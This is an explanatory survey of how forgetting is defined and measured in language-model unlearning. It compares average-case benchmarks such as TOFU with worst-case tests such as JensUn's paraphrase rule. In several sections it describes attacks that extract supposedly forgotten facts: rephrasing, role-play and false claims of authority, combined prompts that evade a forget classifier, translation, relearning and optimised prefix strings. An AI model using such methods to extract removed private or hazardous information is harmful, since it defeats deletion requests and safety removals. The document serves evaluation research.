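# Worst-case and average-case definitions of forgetting in language model unlearning

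## What a definition of forgetting has to specify

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, without training a new model from scratch. The term goes back to the computer scientists Cao and Yang, who in 2015 envisioned systems that could forget data "completely and quickly" (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, 2026).

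A language model consists of a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. No single parameter holds a single document, so an engineer cannot delete a training example from the model like a row from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The engineer can remove the example from the training data and train again, but this is usually too expensive for the largest models. Unlearning methods aim for a similar result by making a smaller change to the existing model, often through a short extra round of training that makes the unwanted text less probable and tries to preserve the model's other behavior.

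People want models to forget for different reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often read this right as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed. Copyright holders object to models that reproduce books, songs or news articles. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their work. Developers also want models that cannot help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This requires removing an ability, which the model may have learned from thousands of individually harmless texts, and nobody can identify a specific record to remove.

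Four terms recur throughout this work. The forget set is the data or facts that the model is supposed to lose, and the retain set is what it is supposed to keep. The unlearned model is the output of the unlearning method. The retrained model is a control, trained from the start without the forget set. In one test from the benchmark *MUSE*, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), the forget set is the text of the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a collection of fan-wiki articles about them. Because the wiki articles are in the retain set, the unlearned model should still be able to answer many questions about Harry Potter.

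Benchmarks specify the forget set, but real requests rarely do. Jha and Allouah (2026) observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who asks a company to make its model stop reproducing a song does not know which web pages, quotations and near-copies in the training data taught the model the lyrics. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of the listed examples, which they call untraining, from removing everything those examples are a sample of, for which they would reserve the word unlearning. A privacy request usually concerns the listed examples, but a request to remove knowledge of nerve agents concerns the whole subject, so removing only the influence of the listed documents would not satisfy it.

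### Leakage, and three ways to add it up

Once the target is settled, a definition needs a measure of how much of it gets out. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a function $h$ that gives each answer a score from 0, for an answer that reveals nothing, to 1, for complete disclosure. The score can be a yes-or-no judgement or a measure of word overlap with the true answer. Language models normally draw their answers at random from a distribution, so one query can produce many answers, and the leakage of a model $M$ on a query $q$ is the average score:

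$$s(M,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(q)}\,[h(y)]$$

With a yes-or-no score, $s(M,q)$ is simply the probability that the model reveals the fact when someone asks $q$ once.

The average-case standard takes the expectation of this quantity over a fixed distribution $D$ of typical queries:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D}\,[s(M,q)]$$

The worst-case standard takes the maximum over a class $\mathcal{A}$:

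$$L_{\max}(M)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(M,a)$$

Here $a$ can be a single query or a whole attack, and for a whole attack $s(M,a)$ is the leakage in whatever the attack produces. A threat model fixes the class $\mathcal{A}$ by stating what the attacker knows, what they can access and their attack budget, which limits the resources they can use. Xu and colleagues build their criterion for successful removal this way, requiring residual influence to stay below a threshold on every route to the information, under every attack condition in the evaluation and at every time of measurement. If any of these tests is missing, the claim of removal is unsupported.

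The class cannot simply contain everything. An attacker who already has the secret can put it in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and then leakage is 1 for any working model, including one whose developers never had the data. Less absurd attackers can guess. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Leak@k*. They asked several models for the number of the bus route that would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, a detail from a news article in the forget set. The correct answer is 669. The retrained model had never had the article in its training data, yet among 64 sampled answers its most revealing one gave 669. (A number so close to 666 is presumably not hard to hit in 64 tries.)

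Hence a third standard, which subtracts what the same attacker gets from the retrained model. With $M_u$ for the unlearned model and $M_r$ for the retrained one,

$$L_{\text{excess}}=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,[\,s(M_u,a)-s(M_r,a)\,]$$

The definition has to subtract the retrained model's success rate from the unlearned model's for each attacker, and only then take the maximum over attackers. Suppose one attacker can guess the fact from either model, and another can extract it only from the unlearned model. Taking each model's maximum first gives 1 for both and a difference of 0, although the unlearned model still holds something that the retrained model lacks. Subtracting first gives a positive difference for the second attacker.

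The control matters most for elaborate attacks, because an attack can supply the information that it seems to recover. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to place before each question of a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology. They estimate that such a string can encode about 1,500 bits, enough to hold the roughly 1,430 bits of answers that the attack appeared to recover. Because this capacity does not show that a string actually carries answers, they also optimised a string on a model that they had overfitted to the test, then placed it before the questions given to the ordinary version of that model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the gain cannot count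 as recovery of forgotten knowledge.

Measuring excess leakage requires a retrained model, which is a drawback because unlearning exists to avoid the cost of retraining. Retraining is feasible for researchers running a small experiment, but usually not for a company with a very large model.

### One wording in a thousand

Suppose a model is meant to have forgotten a phone number, and people ask for the number in 1,000 different wordings, all equally common. If one wording always produces the number and the other 999 never do, average leakage is 0.1% and worst-case leakage is 100%.

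The average matters as well as the maximum because it predicts leaks in ordinary use. A million typical queries to this model produce about 1,000 leaks, even without an attacker. If every wording instead revealed the number with probability 0.1%, the average and the expected number of leaks would stay the same, but the maximum over single queries would drop from 100% to 0.1%. Whether this second model is safer depends on who is asking, since an attacker who can repeat a question 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the number from it.

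A small test can miss the bad wording altogether. One hundred queries drawn at random would fail to include it about 90% of the time, and 1,000 queries about 37% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this mismatch for harmful outputs in general: evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models process billions a day. They separate the worst-query risk, which is the highest probability of a bad output among $n$ queries, from the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

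$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

They also show that a modest sample can give some information about the tail. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But the method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails when someone is searching for the one wording that produces a bad output.

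### What the worst case is the worst of

The phone number example varied the wording of a question. Developers and critics also use "worst case" for the worst of many sampled answers, the hardest data to delete and the strongest method of attack. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Changes in wording include translation and indirect questions as well as paraphrase. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used translations of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model passed the benchmark's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Roman letters, but failed it on the same facts in Hindi's own script. Unlearning can also fail on indirect questions. In *ShadowBench* (2026), one unlearning method cut a Qwen model's word overlap with the true answers from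 0.311 to 0.112 on questions that named the target. On indirect questions about the target, the model's accuracy was still 64.9%, down from 100% before unlearning.

Someone who asks a model the same question many times, sampling a new answer each time, can eventually get even a low-probability answer. Many evaluations miss such answers because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per question. Scholten and colleagues found that ordinary random sampling recovered most of the supposedly unlearned information from models treated with the methods they tested.

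The choice of what to delete also matters, and reports on unlearning can easily leave it out. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with image classifiers and searched for the subset of training data whose influence was hardest to erase, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly deleted data at random. Even a model retrained without these hard subsets classified more of their images correctly than it did with randomly deleted ones, which suggests that part of the difficulty was that the remaining images taught the same thing. In language models, repetition makes facts harder to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others, and then unlearned the people's employers. Accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups,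 but when the model was given the opening of a biography to complete, it kept about 20 points more accuracy for the frequent group. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask whether a method can carry out every possible deletion request. They compared 20 baselines on a toy task made of colour and shape pairs, and only retraining from scratch covered every single-pair deletion.

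Finally, a definition has to specify the attacker's methods. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, count an attack as successful if the deleted answer appears among $B$ candidates, because a thief with 20 password attempts does not need to be right the first time. They set $B$ at 20 and deleted the answers with model editing, which rewrites individual facts in the parameters. An attacker who could only send prompts recovered 29% of the facts by rephrasing the questions, although the edits held for almost every individual paraphrase. An attacker with access to the model's internal states recovered 38%. A defence against the second attack cut its success rate to 2.4%, but their defence against rephrasing barely helped. Other attackers go further by briefly retraining the model until the information returns, which researchers call relearning, or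 by designing an adaptive attack against the particular defence used.

Most published "worst-case" results take the worst case over some variables and an average over others. The 29% in Patil and colleagues' work is a worst case over 20 candidate answers, gathered from many wordings of the question, but it is averaged over facts, so it guarantees nothing about the most exposed fact in the set.

### Three goals under one word

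A definition that specifies a formula and a class of attackers must still specify what "forgotten" means. It can mean that the model does not output the information, that nobody can recover it, or that the model is as it would be if it had never been trained on the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks similar notions, with suppressed behaviour lowest, weakened internal traces above it, and equivalence to a retrained model highest. At the highest level, the defence is supposed to hold against every class of adversary.

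Ranking silence as the weakest definition of forgetting is sound, because a model can withhold information it still retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes that silence depends on the part of the network that turns internal states into words, and that the information can survive in earlier layers. Ranking the as-if-never-trained standard as the strongest is less secure, because a retrained model can still produce the unwanted output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. If every copyrighted picture of the character is removed from the training data, a model may still draw something that resembles him, because it generalises from the remaining data. The as-if-never-trained standard counts this as a success, but the studio is unlikely to agree.

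Nor does silence make a model look untouched. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that an attacker can work out which questions a developer tried to suppress from the changes that unlearning leaves in the model's responses, even where the answers themselves stay hidden. *MUSE* allows for this in its privacy score. The score starts from a test that tries to tell forget-set texts from texts that the model never had in training, and it compares the test's success on the unlearned model, $\text{AUC}_u$, with its success on the retrained model, $\text{AUC}_r$:

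$$\frac{\text{AUC}_u-\text{AUC}_r}{\text{AUC}_r}$$

A good result is close to zero. A large value in either direction is a failure, because an abnormally low probability for a text also reveals that somebody tampered with the model. Excess leakage, as defined above, measures only one direction. A full definition of "as if never trained" requires that no observer be able to tell the two models apart, which cryptographers would formalize as a game between a challenger and an adversary.

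Researchers disagree about which goal should be called unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in a position paper on the overuse of the term, would reserve "machine unlearning" for (approximate) indistinguishability from retraining and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. Their best example is a model trained on somebody's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model can decline every question in that dataset and still keep the general skill it learned from the data, and testing whether it declines would not detect this. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) take the other side in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They ask whether anyone should prefer a model that never trained on a person's data but may still reveal private facts about that person to one that did train on the data but is certified not to reveal them.

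The main example given of such a guarantee is conformal prediction, a statistical technique that bounds how often something goes wrong on queries that resemble those used to calibrate it. This average-case guarantee is useful against ordinary users, but it does not hold against an attacker who deliberately chooses unusual queries.

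## TOFU: judging forgetting by ordinary questions

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is one of the most widely used average-case tests of unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues released it in January 2024. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

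### Two hundred invented authors

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Their prompts fixed each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations. In a trial run without these details, GPT-4 had most of its authors born between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on the pairs. Because the authors are invented, a model can have learned about them only from this fine-tuning, so the researchers know exactly what it has to forget.

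Training raised Llama's word overlap with the true answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The overlap was already 0.36 before Llama had learned anything about these people because the answers repeat much of the questions' wording. A model can therefore match a third of an answer without having learned the fact in it. For this reason, TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, which is a fresh copy of Llama or Phi trained only on the authors who are not meant to be forgotten. Retraining takes little compute because the experimenters repeat only the last, short stage of training.

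The benchmark has three forget sets, containing 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. That is 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 questions.

### From answers to one score

TOFU does not judge forgetting by the text that a model writes. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to answers prepared in advance. One question asks what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the true answer is historical fiction. Training inflates the probability of the exact sentence that the model saw, so Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer, and compare it with five false answers $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$ written in the same form (one says romance). The truth ratio for a question $q$ is

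$$R(q)=\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponent corrects for length. A ratio far below 1 means that the model favours the truth. A ratio near 1 means that it has no clear preference.

The experimenters calculate this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model. They then compare the two lists with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value $x$, let $F_u(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_r(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

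$$D=\max_x|F_u(x)-F_r(x)|$$

It converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality and uses it to score forgetting. A low value means the models differ detectably, and a value above a threshold counts as a pass. Maini and colleagues use the conventional threshold of 0.05, whereas Lizzo and Heck use 0.1.

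A separate score, model utility, summarises how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. It is needed because a model that unlearning has reduced to gibberish may be as likely to give false answers as true ones, and so can score well on forgetting. Maini and colleagues saw models break down in this way, including one that answered a question about an author's career plans with a sentence ending in "running running running".

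None of the four simple methods in the original paper worked. On the 1% split, forget quality for Llama never rose above 0.01, and on the larger splits the models that scored well had become unusable. Progress after that was fast, and by June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% split.

### What a high p-value shows

A high p-value means that the test did not find a difference. How much this is worth depends on how large a difference the test could have found, and on the 1% split the answer is only a very large one. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula in Maini and colleagues' appendix simplifies to approximately

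$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Forget quality has a ceiling of 1, and its formula has the number of questions in the exponent, so the same gap gets very different scores on different splits. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.40 on the 1% split, which passes comfortably. The same gap gives 0.0007 on the 5% split and 0.0000002 on the 10% split.

The table below compares the gap at which a model just passes with the gap for a Llama model that has had no unlearning. The last column is calculated backwards from the p-values that Maini and colleagues report.

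| Split | Questions | Largest gap that passes at 0.05 | Gap with no unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

An unlearning method passes on the 1% split if it closes about a third of the distance between the model trained on all the data and the retrained model, but it has to close about 70% on the 10% split. A deletion request from one person would be smaller than either split, and with 20 questions about a single author, a method would pass with any gap up to about 0.43.

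Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) makes this distinction explicitly when it applies the same test to image statistics. Data that pass are indistinguishable from the model's, but the pass does not count as evidence for the model. To support a claim of sameness, an experimenter would have to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the data rule out anything larger, but forty questions could rule out only large gaps.

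The test does not measure the worst case over questions, even though the formula for $D$ contains a maximum. One question out of 40 can move the curve by at most 0.025, so a model could reveal one author's birthplace to everyone who asks and still score close to 1. The test also does not account for which question each ratio came from. If the unlearned model strongly favours the truth on question 7, which it remembers, and the retrained model does so on question 12, where the truth is easy to guess, the two effects cancel. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a related criticism of privacy tests in this field, nearly all of which pick records at random, regardless of how strongly the model memorised each one.

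The test can also fail a model that has nothing to forget. Maini and colleagues ran it on the original Llama model, which had never been trained on any of the 200 authors. The model scored 0.17 on the 1% split, but 0.03 on the 5% split and 0.003 on the 10% split, both below the 0.05 threshold. Unlike the retrained model, it had never learned about the remaining 180 or 190 authors or the style of the answers. A fail therefore shows that a model differs from the retrained one, but not necessarily that it remembers facts it was supposed to forget.

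### The case for ordinary questions

These are faults in one test, and some would shrink if it had more questions. The reasons for preferring an average-case standard apply beyond this test.

The obvious reason to test with ordinary questions is that it takes little computing time. Someone developing an unlearning method needs a test that they can run after every change. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides shared software for TOFU and two other benchmarks, and an experiment with its smallest model takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card. By comparison, a 2023 competition on unlearning proposed an evaluation that required more than 500 copies of each model. An exact comparison isn't possible in practice either. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring the full difference between an unlearned and a retrained language model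 would mean averaging over every possible input. Every practical test therefore uses a sample of inputs, and ordinary questions are a reasonable sample to start with.

Fixed questions also give results that other people can repeat and compare. When an attack on a model fails, a reader cannot tell whether the model was strong or the attacker was weak, and a score from last year's attacker is not comparable with one from this year's. TOFU's score involves no attacker. Dorna and colleagues used this to compare eight methods on equal terms, with 27 rounds of tuning for each. SimNPO, a method that trains the model to give lower probability to the answers in the forget set, came first with a combined score of 0.53 for forgetting, privacy and utility. The retrained model scored 0.58. (The ranking changes with the way of combining the scores, as they acknowledge.)

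They also checked whether the measures track knowledge. They trained 30 models with the forget set in various forms and 30 without it, then tested how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups. A version of the truth ratio did best, at 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did much worse in their stress tests, especially when they trained unlearned models on the forgotten data again. It is therefore better for detecting whether a model has learned something than for predicting whether an unlearned model will stay as it is.

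Maini and colleagues consider a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about this person will type a plain question rather than try to break the model. If the model no longer answers plain questions about the person, most of the exposure they were worried about is gone, even if a determined attacker could still extract the information. A worst-case score does not reflect this reduction.

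Finally, the target is reachable. The standard is a retrained model, and when Maini and colleagues compared retrained models with one another on forget-set questions, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. A developer can therefore know when to stop, whereas requiring that no attacker ever succeed provides no stopping point, because someone can always try another attack. Ordinary questions are also enough to reject bad methods, since they showed without an adversary that the four original ones had failed.

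This is a good case for average-case testing, but TOFU meets only part of it. Dorna and colleagues note that the benchmark reuses the questions from training, so they switched to paraphrases. The original score therefore covers a narrower set of questions than real users would ask. Thaker and colleagues assumed only well-meaning users who write normal English and stay on the benchmark's topic. Small changes to the questions still exposed supposedly forgotten information, particularly when a question depended on both forgotten and retained material. A better sample of ordinary questions would answer both objections while keeping the standard average-case.

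### SimNPO under attack

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (August 2026) took models that did well on TOFU and tried to recover the forgotten facts. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 TOFU authors and applied several unlearning methods to it. On the 1% split, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.999. With 40 questions, this means the two curves were never more than about three questions apart.

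They then attacked four of the unlearned models, using the same 40 questions and eight suites of prompts. The suites included role-play, false claims of authority, rewording and text completion. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised the ones that failed. A third model, the judge, compared each response with the true answer and scored it for leakage from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. SimNPO leaked in 239 of the 320 combinations of question and suite (74.7%).

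| Model | Forget quality | Leaks, all eight suites | Leaks, direct wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. AltPO also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the forgotten material. Models trained with any of these four methods leaked almost as often as the model with no unlearning.

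The last column is surprising because the prompts in the direct suite are barely adversarial. One of them asks the original question and adds a request to answer fully from the training data. If this is enough to produce leaks in 80% of cases, the difference between ordinary and adversarial questions cannot fully explain the gap between 0.999 and 74.7%. The two numbers also come from different measurements, since the first compares the probabilities of prepared answers and the second is based on a judge's scores for what the model writes. Separating these effects would require the judge's scores for the original questions.

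The threshold of 0.2 looks low, and the choice matters, but raising it would not fix the problem. One of the researchers read ten of the responses without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the judge gave 0.739 to a response from SimNPO's model that described an author's father as an architect and his mother as a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Several correct responses scored lower, including one at 0.412 and one at 0.190. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge would have agreed with the researcher on six of the ten responses, and with a threshold of 0.8, on five.

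So the scores themselves are unreliable, at least in this small, hand-picked sample. Two other responses in the sample wrongly described an invented novelist as a writer on computer programming, and they scored 0.189 and 0.213. Wrong answers can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, and a small change in the threshold could change the leak rate considerably. Across all 1,280 responses, the judge's scores also correlated strongly (0.924) with word overlap, which can be substantial even for a model without the relevant knowledge, as it was for the original Llama model.

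Attacking a retrained model would show how much this matters, but Gupta and colleagues do not report doing so. Their comparison with the model that had no unlearning, which scored 87.5%, gives only the top of the scale. SimNPO's average excess leakage would be about 65 percentage points if a retrained model scored 10% under the same attacks, and about 15 if it scored 60%. Their main example illustrates the difficulty, because SimNPO's model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is also what anyone would guess from the name.

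Other responses are much harder to explain as guesses. When asked how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his writing, the NPO model reproduced the whole training answer word for word, including the father's artistic skills and the mother's expertise in sociology. Yet this model had a forget quality of 0.919. The truth ratio may explain the mismatch, because it uses a paraphrase in place of the training sentence. A model could stop preferring the paraphrase to the false answers and still be able to recite the original.

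*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), whose method Gupta and colleagues based their attacks on, provides supporting evidence from a stricter judge, one that did not count answers scoring around 0.80 as leaks. On the 10% split, a SimNPO model still leaked on 60% of questions under attack, compared with 2% when the questions were asked plainly. The attacking model had access to the correct answers while it wrote its prompts, so the prompts may have supplied some of the information in the answers.

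The 74.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much SimNPO's model remembers. But the verbatim answer from NPO is enough to show that a model can pass TOFU comfortably and still reproduce text from the forget set when given the right prompt.

### What a pass entitles someone to claim

The results justify only the claim that a statistical test on 40 fixed questions did not detect a difference between the SimNPO model's truth ratios and those of a retrained model. Anyone who makes such a claim should also give the split and the model utility, because the test is much easier to pass on the 1% split than on the 10% split, and a broken model can sometimes pass on either.

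Lizzo and Heck argue that a fixed test supports only a claim of success on that benchmark, even when broader testing would take too many resources. This seems right, including for claims about ordinary users. To claim that few people will come across the forgotten facts, a developer has to check the model's answers to realistic questions, as Rybak and colleagues did when they measured 2%. Forget quality does not measure how often people would come across those facts. Lee and colleagues also credit TOFU with only two of the six criteria in their own benchmark, removing knowledge and preserving utility. These leave out verbatim copying and signs that the data was ever in the training set, which the data's owner might also care about.

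It still makes sense to require a pass before running more resource-intensive tests. If a company has deleted one person's data and its model passes, it can report the result to that person, but this evidence isn't enough for it to say that the information is gone.

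## JensUn: requiring every rewording of a question to fail

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) proposed an unlearning method called JensUn and a rule for testing whether a model has forgotten a fact. They ask about each fact in many wordings and count it as forgotten only if the model gets every one of them wrong.

Let $I_{ij}$ be 1 if the model correctly answers wording $j$ of the question about fact $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ facts and $k$ wordings of each, the score is

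$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} I_{ij}$$

This is the share of facts that leak under at least one wording, so lower is better. It takes the worst case over wordings but still averages over facts.

The idea comes from Thaker and colleagues, who joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A retrained model makes up an answer to the first and answers the second correctly. One unlearned model refused to answer either. Another method uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten authors, but the classifier did not flag the combined prompt, and the model answered both questions correctly. Singh and colleagues adapted this by placing three randomly chosen items from the retain set before a question. They ask every paraphrase once on its own and once after three such items.

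Their main dataset, Lesser-Known Facts, has 100 questions to forget and 400 to retain. The forget set covers five historical events, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. One question is how many seconds into its flight the space shuttle Challenger broke apart (73). Models have usually learned such facts in ordinary training, whereas a model must first be trained on TOFU's invented ones. Three small language models each wrote five paraphrases of every forget-set question, and the lead-ins bring the total to 30 prompts per fact. Singh and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because a model that guesses will almost certainly get at least one of 15 wordings right.

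### Who decides that an answer is right

Many benchmarks score answers by word overlap, usually with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Singh and colleagues show how badly this can work for facts by scoring three responses against the sentence "The capital of France is Paris."

| Response | Word overlap | Correct? |
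|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | Yes |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | Yes |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | No |

An unlearning test gives its highest score to a wrong answer, so a model can appear to have forgotten a fact when it has only changed the phrasing. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that a model trained with NPO reworded the content it was supposed to forget.

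Singh and colleagues therefore use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. It receives the question, the true answer and the response, and returns yes or no. They instruct it to accept a surname without a first name, and to count a response that both asserts and denies the fact as a leak. Six people checked its verdicts on 360 responses and mostly agreed with them.

A judge that is accurate on single answers can still distort a worst-case score, because one mistaken "yes" marks a fact as leaked. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of bad answers, and its errors were independent, it would report a leak for 26% of fully forgotten facts with 30 prompts per fact. JensUn's results suggest that such errors are rare when a model replies "No idea". They may be more common for methods whose models give plausible wrong answers, such as attributing Iceland's fishing limit to a "Paris Agreement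 on fishing".

### What the extra wordings found

On Lesser-Known Facts, the original Llama-3.2-3B model's measured knowledge rose by 31 points, to 76%, when Singh and colleagues switched from one question per fact to the worst case across rewordings. This model had not been through unlearning, so the single questions had missed much of its knowledge.

The main text gives a rise of up to 29 points for unlearned models, which looks too low. The appendix gives a rise of 43 points for RMU in what appears to be the same experiment. It also shows RMU going from 10% on the single question to 46% with paraphrases alone.

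They also tested ten targets from RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. The worst-case score was 17 points higher than the ordinary score for the original model, and between 6 and 28 points higher across unlearning methods. The caption of their opening chart gives 15 paraphrases for this test, but nine is almost certainly right, because the main text gives nine and the appendix lists three from each of three models. A model treated with GradDiff, which trains against the forget set and for the retain set at the same time, answered 0% of the original questions correctly but 11.5% in at least one paraphrase.

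JensUn did best overall under this standard. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for both goals, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and cannot exceed $\log 2$. This limit is useful because older methods can keep improving their training objective by making the true answer ever less probable, even after the model has started to produce gibberish.

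The table gives the percentage of facts that leaked in at least one wording.

| Model | Lesser-Known Facts, Llama-3.2-3B | Lesser-Known Facts, Phi-3 Mini | RWKU questions, Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76 | 82 | 78.6 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 45 | 42.7 |
| NPO | 6 | 1 | 50.4 |
| GradDiff | 2 | 2 | 22.1 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 6.1 |

The 0% that Singh and colleagues emphasise comes from one model on one dataset. They tested only 100 facts, so the true rate on similar facts could be as high as about 3%. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, JensUn still leaked 16.3%. Plain gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set, also reached 0% on Llama, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything, whereas JensUn's model stayed almost as useful as the original.

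When Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned Llama model further on 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions, its worst-case score rose from 0% to 27%. The new questions did not contain the answers, so the model must still have held much of the information it recovered when it scored 0%. Running JensUn for ten times as many steps reduced the score after this further training to 8%.

### Why more tries give a higher score

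Adding a paraphrase can only raise a worst-case score or leave it unchanged, because no later failure cancels an earlier success. If every wording has an independent probability $p$ of producing the fact, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ wordings is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 5%, the chance of drawing the fact out of the same model at least once is 5% with one prompt, 37% with nine, 54% with 15 and 79% with 30. A worst-case percentage therefore means little without the number of prompts, and the results on RWKU and Lesser-Known Facts are not directly comparable.

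A model's answers to paraphrases of the same question are far from independent. The original Llama model answered 46% of the single questions correctly. If it had an independent 46% chance on each paraphrase, it would have answered at least one of 15 correctly for practically every fact. It did so for only 72% of facts, about what two independent tries would give. For RMU, independence would have raised the score from 10% to 79%, but the actual score was 46%, equivalent to about six independent tries.

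One reason is that some facts are better known than others. A model that has learned the 73 seconds will probably give the number however someone asks, and one that never learned it will fail every time. The paraphrases also resemble one another, because the three models that wrote them had the same instructions. RMU's larger number of effective tries may mean it blocked some wordings of a fact and missed others, although differences between the facts could produce the same pattern.

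The variety of rewordings therefore matters more than their number. When Singh and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank versions and hints to their test, only NPO's score changed, by one point. That is reasonable evidence that they had nearly exhausted simple English rewordings on this dataset. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) has since followed their approach, but *SAUL* (2026) tests its method on only one paraphrase per TOFU question, with instructions to avoid copying more than three consecutive words. A single paraphrase can show that a method depends on the exact wording, but it will miss many of the leaks that 15 would find.

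### The same facts in another language

Translation changes the wording much more than an English paraphrase does. Lizzo and Heck unlearned a Llama 3 model in English, then gave it a translated TOFU test. It failed only in native-script Hindi. On the 10% split, its p-values were 0.257 in English, 0.197 in Spanish and 0.0396 in native-script Hindi, against a pass mark of 0.1.

Calculated from the p-values, the largest gap between the unlearned and retrained models' curves shrank from about 0.31 to 0.10 in Hindi and from about 0.27 to 0.08 in Spanish. The pass mark corresponds to a gap of 0.087, so Hindi failed narrowly. Most of the effect of unlearning in English carried over to Hindi, and the pass mark exaggerates the difference between the two languages.

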